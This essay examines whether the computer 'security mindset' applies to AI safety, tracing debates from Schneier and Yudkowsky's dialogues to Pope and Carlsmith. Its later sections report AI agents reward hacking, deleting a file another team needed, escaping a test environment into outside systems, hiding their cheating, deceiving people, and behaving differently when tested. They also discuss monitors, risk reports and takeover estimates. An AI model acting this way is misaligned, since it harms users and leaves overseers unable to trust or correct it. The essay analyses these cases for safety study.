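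Both the Arbital article and the first dialogue quote Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who replied to Schneier's essay when it was new. In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, published by Princeton CITP, Felten noted that even Schneier named no terrible consequence of mailing ants to a stranger. He wrote that security people dislike such failures anyway because a clever attacker can combine several harmless ones into something dangerous.

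Felten's example was donotreply.com. Airlines and other companies that didn't want replies to their emails sent them from made-up addresses at this domain, which they did not control. Someone registered it and began to receive whatever came back, including automatic notices about undeliverable messages. Some of these notices contained copies of the original emails, with bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by foreseeing what might arrive at the address, or by not using the address simply because no good would come of it. Felten preferred the second approach, which works even for people who aren't clever enough to foresee the danger. One reader was surprised that so few people knew of RFC 2606, which reserves certain domain names for uses like testing so that nobody can register them.

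Coral cares most that the companies had a false belief about where their mail went, whether or not anyone was likely to exploit it. She praises the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, for treating any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. A reader, Vadim Fomin, reported that according to a friend who follows the project, OpenBSD sometimes crashes on purpose because stopping can be safer than carrying on. This weakens the example a little, but a planned crash doesn't show that the designers misunderstood their system.

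Some of Felten's readers objected, as some of Schneier's had, that good engineers already think this way. One of them, Richard, argued that when a system handles billions of events, accidents will expose faults that no human attacker would find. A few billion random events will probably expose a one-in-a-billion fault, but they have no realistic chance of exposing one like that in the one-kilobyte example, which occurs once in 10²³⁰⁰ inputs.

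### Why Mr. Topaz cannot add security later

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million for drones that will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber raises the subject, he answers that of course nobody will program the drones to give money to just anyone.

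Coral says a company can't add security to a product afterwards. An attacker can exploit any part of the system he can reach, and any part that interacts with those parts, so adding a password prompt to the finished product leaves most of the weaknesses in place. The designers also have to limit what the product does. By her account, OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers couldn't review that much code with the same care. She expects a secure version of a new product to take two years longer or 50% longer, whichever is less, and calls this very optimistic. Better methods won't eliminate the delay relative to a careless competitor, who can use the same methods and skip the checks.

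John Maxwell, a LessWrong commenter who had recently taken a class in computer security, thought Coral was wrong that every part needs this treatment. Qubes, another operating system, runs programs in separate compartments, so to a first approximation only the software that separates them has to be flawless. Qubes is a good counterexample to Coral's claim in the second dialogue, but it follows her advice in the first, because its designers no longer have to assume that every program is safe.

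Amber next suggests appointing an adviser. Coral thinks an adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure, and would run out of goodwill long before the drones were secure. The job needs someone with the standing of a cofounder. Worse, a leader who lacks the skill may be unable to tell who has it, and will hire whoever sounds most concerned about safety. One reader described a medical-equipment company that put one of its developers in charge of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants and hire real experts. But at another large company, the same reader said, the security staff got tired of having no influence and quit. An organization can therefore acquire the skill, but Mr. Topaz is in a hurry, and the medical-equipment company took years.

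Amber still wants Coral to try, since raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral replies that help tends to multiply the odds, and does not add percentage points. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Some tactful advice might make his odds five times better, which leaves them at 200,000 to 1. The same improvement would be worth far more to a project that began with a 15% chance:

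| Chance before | Odds of success before | Odds five times better | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 200,000 | 0.0005% |
| 15% | 15 to 85 | 75 to 85 | 47% |
| 95% | 95 to 5 | 475 to 5 | 99% |

These chances form the S-shaped "logistic" curve of the title when plotted against effort, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The arithmetic is correct, but Coral's conclusion depends almost entirely on her starting figure. Her only support for that figure is a secondhand impression of Mr. Topaz's attitude. If he began with a 5% chance, the same advice would raise it to about 21%, and Amber would be right to press for that advice.

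### Is deep security a separate talent?

Coral suspects that many people with ordinary paranoia will never manage deep security. Maxwell objected mainly that ordinary paranoia and deep security lie on a continuum. If people either had security ability or lacked it, he would expect exam scores in his class to form two clusters, but they formed one. He also thought that most insecure software had a more mundane explanation. At a company where he had worked, an attack succeeded because an engineer used the standard print function on a public web page instead of the safe one. Anyone could have found the mistake by searching the code for the standard function, but nobody had been given much reason to look.

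Amber makes a similar objection in the dialogue. Coral answers that real categories are often fuzzy, and that the distinction remains whether one calls it qualitative or quantitative. This is a good answer about designs, because hashing passwords removes an assumption and hiding them doesn't, however gradually people learn to notice the difference. It is a weaker answer about people, because if the ability to notice is a matter of degree, training should take many of them further than Coral expects. Maxwell's exam doesn't settle this, since it may have tested only what the class taught. But Yudkowsky's evidence is no better, since he relies on Schneier's speculation and on the poor security of the internet, which weak incentives could explain equally well.

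Maxwell also pointed to PayPal, whose founders didn't anticipate fraud but succeeded largely because they became so good at fighting it. PayPal could learn this way because it survived its early losses. Coral accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is often sensible when a failure destroys nothing important. She asks whether the drone company could reimburse every customer if it lost everything in transit on a single day, and Amber says it could not.

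### From the 2013 post to the dialogues

The first dialogue and MIRI's 2013 post quote the same passage from Schneier with different cuts. Yudkowsky included Schneier's remarks about compulsion and his doubts about teaching the mindset, both of which Muehlhauser had left out, and dropped the sentence about thinking like an attacker. Both changes suit his argument that the mindset is a rare talent and that optimization matters more than malice.

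Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both treated the mindset as a trait to look for in people. Muehlhauser listed questions that a promising researcher would ask. The Arbital article describes a test in which MIRI's senior researchers would ask a newcomer to write a short program that would do something useful, or else destroy the world, if it ran on a computer with unlimited power. They would then argue about what the program would really do.

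In 2017, Yudkowsky distinguished ordinary paranoia from deep security. Muehlhauser's example of the fatal prophecy would mostly count as ordinary paranoia, because someone imagined one way for the machine to fail, and a designer could respond by forbidding that one answer. Stuart Armstrong's oracle, which earns its score only from answers that nobody reads, is closer to deep security because it removes the machine's reason to influence the reader. Muehlhauser came nearest to deep security when he asked whether a formalism captures "what we really care about", because the whole design depends on the assumption that it does, but he didn't suggest a way to remove that assumption.

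The safety story also makes his closing advice to think with probabilities somewhat more concrete. A researcher can at least ask how likely each claim in the story is to be true, and which failures would make several claims false at once. But the dialogues give no rule for when to stop searching for missing claims.

The post may not have led to the dialogues, since the text of the first one on MIRI's website doesn't mention Muehlhauser. The two men had shared these ideas for years. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser summarizes views he shared with Yudkowsky, including that the easiest route to advanced AI would probably look very different from a system built "from the ground up" with safety in mind. Yudkowsky had also simplified the prophecy example before Muehlhauser used it. The post anticipated part of the later account, and Yudkowsky probably influenced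 Muehlhauser to some extent.

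## Is AI safety like computer security? Objections and evidence to 2026

The first objections to Yudkowsky's comparison appeared in the comments below it on Arbital. One commenter, who described their disagreements with MIRI as fairly mild, pointed out that advice to adopt the security mindset is usually a claim about costs. A bank that looks for obscure flaws in its software spends more on security and has fewer break-ins. The commenter thought AI researchers faced a different choice because existing proposals for safe AI already had defects that looked fatal. Some would make an AI 100 times as expensive to run, and others would work only if AI developed in one unlikely way. Time spent on exotic failures would leave less time to work on these defects.

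To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose a proposal has a 90% chance of failing because it costs too much and, independently, a 50% chance of failing through some strange flaw. Its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Halving the first risk raises this to 27.5%, while halving the second raises it only to 7.5%. But if the strange flaw is certain to be fatal, cutting the cost achieves nothing. The commenter allowed for this, saying that anyone who wanted to put exotic failures first should show that they doom every plan that ignores them, or that they are more likely or easier to fix. The attempts so far mostly relied on AI improving very suddenly, which the commenter found implausible.

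The commenter therefore planned to look for workable approaches first and adopt the security mindset later, and guessed that this would also have suited the early days of cryptography. Coral's warning that nobody can add security to a finished product doesn't apply here, because the commenter was talking about the order of research, before any product existed. The plan is reasonable while AI systems are too weak to do much damage, but somebody has to notice when that changes.

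The other objection on the page was that Yudkowsky had confused stating the wrong goal with a system acquiring a different goal in training. Yudkowsky compared training with evolution and also used Go as an example. A program trained to play Go ends up pursuing something related to winning, and with some work its designers can make that goal close enough to winning that the program wins. This is possible because a Go board is a small environment with exact rules.

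He thought AI safety resembled computer security in what designers can conclude after fixing the problems they know about. A programmer who has fixed every hole she knows about still can't assume that the system is secure. Likewise, a designer who has removed every difference he found between the intended goal and the AI's actual goal doesn't know what differences remain. Both should write down why they think any remaining problems are harmless and let other people look for flaws in the reasoning. This is good advice, but it applies equally to designing bridges. The AI case is special because the AI might conceal the remaining difference, though that was still hypothetical in 2017.

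### Rare failures without an enemy

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) takes this possibility seriously. It describes a hypothetical bridge that, if built slightly wrong, looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can bring down itself and every other bridge. It contrasts this with AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that only "rather incompetent" designers would lack a way to correct an AI's objective when it behaved badly. Such corrections work well for accidents, but an intruder in a government computer system is already acting against the owner by the time the owner notices.

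A commenter on the essay took a position in between, arguing that security against a much smarter opponent is so difficult that designers should try never to need it. They might, for example, solve the problem for a small increase in intelligence and use the resulting AI to help design the next one. No opponent would then be working against their safety checks. But a chance failure could create one and would be hard to correct, so the designers would still need very low failure rates. The commenter was assuming gradual progress, and would be much less optimistic if progress were sudden.

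This seems to describe the problem better than either the bridge comparison or LeCun's remark. It explains why people who see no adversary in today's training methods might still want to be as careful as security professionals.

### Quintin Pope's case against the analogy

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a response to a podcast interview, rejected the comparison almost entirely. Pope argued that most fields are unlike computer security, which is why most people find the security mindset strange. He also thought machine learning was too odd for intuitions from any older field to fit. Researchers can swap neighboring layers of a neural network and lose little performance. They can also add together the changes from separate rounds of training and get a model good at several tasks. Cryptographic systems tolerate changes much less well. For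 example, password systems add a random string called a salt before hashing, and adding it afterwards makes it nearly useless.

These examples show that neural networks keep working when their parts are altered. But Yudkowsky was worried about errors in the goal, and a network that still works after its layers are swapped could be pursuing the wrong goal.

Pope had a better argument about adversaries. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will concentrate on what gets through. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time will go on doing so, because the training algorithm doesn't adapt to defeat it. Pope agreed that users attack AI systems, and that ChatGPT's restrictions quickly failed against a clever user. But ChatGPT did not itself steer ordinary conversations towards whatever would make it misbehave. Enough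 pain or hunger could make any person act badly too, but decent people try to avoid such situations, and Pope thought an AI could do the same.

He also observed that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, and imagined a parenting manual on how to "Provably Ensure" that children have exactly the intended goals. A reader with three small children recommended that he look into childproofing. The reader conceded that childproofing has little to do with values, and suggested Direct Instruction as a closer parallel. This teaching method uses many carefully designed examples so that pupils reliably infer the right rule.

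The same reader thought the essential difference between ordinary software engineering and security was whether the system is "thinking back". Because an AI is intelligent, the reader argued, its designer should always ask what happens if it thinks about the safety measure. Pope replied that the laws governing training do not think back. He agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, and that the security mindset would be appropriate if training produced one. The reader answered that this was too late, because designers choose the scoring rule and the training data before training, and if most choices lead to a misaligned AI, they need the security mindset to find choices that don't.

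By this point Pope and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how often training goes wrong, which an analogy can't settle. Pope wanted to avoid creating hostile intelligences in the first place, and acknowledged that Yudkowsky shared this goal but thought it much harder to achieve.

Pope's point about adversaries also doesn't answer Coral's argument in the 2017 dialogue, which requires a powerful search but no malice. He answered that argument separately. Water minimizes its potential energy by running downhill, he wrote, but it never digs a lake deeper so that it can sink further. In the same way, training makes a language model good at predicting text without making it look for ways to see more predictable text. The reader then asked about specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. Pope called preventing this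 the actual alignment question. He thought researchers had already made enormous progress on it, mostly by training large models on so much text that they generalize sensibly from limited instructions.

Another commenter on LessWrong complained that people there had misunderstood security. Practicing security researchers, the commenter said, want a demonstration before they believe in a vulnerability, because anybody can imagine one. This makes Muehlhauser's warning against infinite skepticism somewhat more specific. Requiring a demonstration is sensible when someone claims that a system has a particular hole, but it doesn't support the claim that a system has no holes.

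### How exact must an AI's motives be?

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Yudkowsky had been openly pessimistic for some time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, begins with Yudkowsky's 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

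Joe Carlsmith answered one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. The argument is that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behavior, but that lead to catastrophe when the AI becomes much more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. This is close to Coral's reasoning that a slight flaw is enough, because a sufficiently powerful search will find the place where it matters.

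Carlsmith accepted this for an AI that pursues long-term goals with great power and accepts no correction, but he denied that anyone needs to build one. He wanted AIs that follow instructions safely, and the important motives for this are those that make an AI refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power. Such motives apply to the actions themselves, much as a person may refuse to steal without weighing the long-term results. They can be strange and imperfect as long as the AI refuses in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

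Carlsmith compared this with image recognition. Researchers can construct pictures that fool a classifier but would not fool a person, yet the classifier may still be reliable enough for practical use. The comparison works only if nothing is searching for the cases that fail, as when a classifier sorts holiday photographs. An AI planning how to complete a difficult task does search. Carlsmith recognized the danger that an AI with a long-term goal would find the nearest plan its scruples don't forbid. He also admitted that his argument gave no extra reassurance about AIs that only pretend to be aligned, and he called it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power.

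Carlsmith's reply to the analogy with evolution, which Yudkowsky had used on Arbital, is more convincing. He argued that evolution couldn't give people the goal of spreading their genes because, until recently, people had no concept of genes. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in their training, so later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith also complained that worried observers count each case of bad AI behavior as evidence and ignore the many cases of good behavior. He noted that the misbehavior seen so far mostly served goals people could understand, including finishing the task.

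### How often AI agents cheat

Pope's optimism about specification gaming can now be tested against measurements. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan calls this behavior reward hacking. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the term also covers agents that cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, asked to free up space in file storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, a result that satisfied the request, as with the fatal prophecy in Muehlhauser's post.

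The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The last column is a rough calculation that treats runs as independent.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 8% |
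| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

The best result supports Pope's view that developers can make much progress without a perfect defense. The worst results count against his comparison to water, because an agent that cheats in more than half its runs does take opportunities to raise its score. However, Pope was writing about models that predict text, and developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards results directly.

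His figure of 99% described a training method that nearly always produces an AI with good values, whereas Gray Swan measured how often a given AI behaves well. People use the same AI repeatedly, and at a rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one instance of cheating in 100 independent runs is about 55%. That may be tolerable if the result is a deleted file, but not if it is an action that nobody can reverse.

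The figures don't show why some models cheat less. OpenAI may have searched harder for failures, or its training may have worked better for some other reason. Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so company-wide habits can't be the whole explanation. A proper test would compare similar models, some whose developers looked for failures in advance and some whose developers didn't. Gray Swan's test was not designed to do that.

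### From cheating to deception

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes situations. Gray Swan's rates alone can't establish this, since an agent might cut corners on a chore and behave well when it matters. But InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. It also describes a July case in which OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that case, specification gaming led to a security incident in the ordinary sense without requiring a hostile goal.

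Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated without being prompted to. Most did not admit it when asked. The institute used another AI to review each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases.

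These results are relevant to Pope's condition that the security mindset becomes appropriate once a misaligned AI exists. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. Such an agent is "thinking back" in the reader's sense, even if its only goal is to finish its work. The catalogue doesn't show how common this behavior is, because it doesn't count the times agents behaved properly.

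Paul Christiano drew a much more alarming conclusion at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI to give answers that people rate highly. Field (2026) writes in *Sock puppets* that he and Geoffrey Hinton are concerned that AI systems are learning to game the grading instead of helping people.

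Christiano's example came from a UK AISI test in which a model deceived people who stood in the way of its task. This appears to be the incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which records that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The incident does show that a model pursuing a test score can deceive people outside the test. Predicting a takeover from such behavior requires further assumptions about how capable these systems will become and whether anyone will stop them, and Christiano's coin-flip estimate reflects his judgment about those.

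*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants. A low rate of cheating in any such test may therefore overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. This was the hypothetical part of Yudkowsky's answer on Arbital, and it is now a practical problem for anyone who relies on tests.

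### A safety story and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to what Coral called a safety story. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. The report also claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means that Anthropic has considered the threats that matter.

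Coral's story about passwords had no such claim, and it failed there because she had left out the thief who steals the file. Stating the claim lets critics challenge it, but evidence for the other seven does not make it true. The claims may also fail together, like Amber's hidden keys. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. If so, its estimates of the models' capabilities and inclinations could both be wrong, to the extent that they rely on tests.

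In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, more than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

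Anthropic's first claim, about covert capabilities, will become harder to defend as models improve. It also doesn't settle whether an AI would hurt people if it could do anything it liked, which is the question Yudkowsky wanted designers to ask. The claims about safeguards concern catastrophic harm, so they can be true even if specification gaming that does little damage is frequent.

One part of Anthropic's argument resembles a trial of Muehlhauser's advice. The company cites its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", which presumably means training that researchers set up to go wrong. These exercises can test whether a developer's checks would catch a misaligned model. Anthropic concluded from them only that it was "somewhat unlikely" to have missed severe, general misalignment. Catching a misaligned model is also different from preventing one. Neither METR's review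 nor Christiano's warning compares developers who search for failures with developers who don't.
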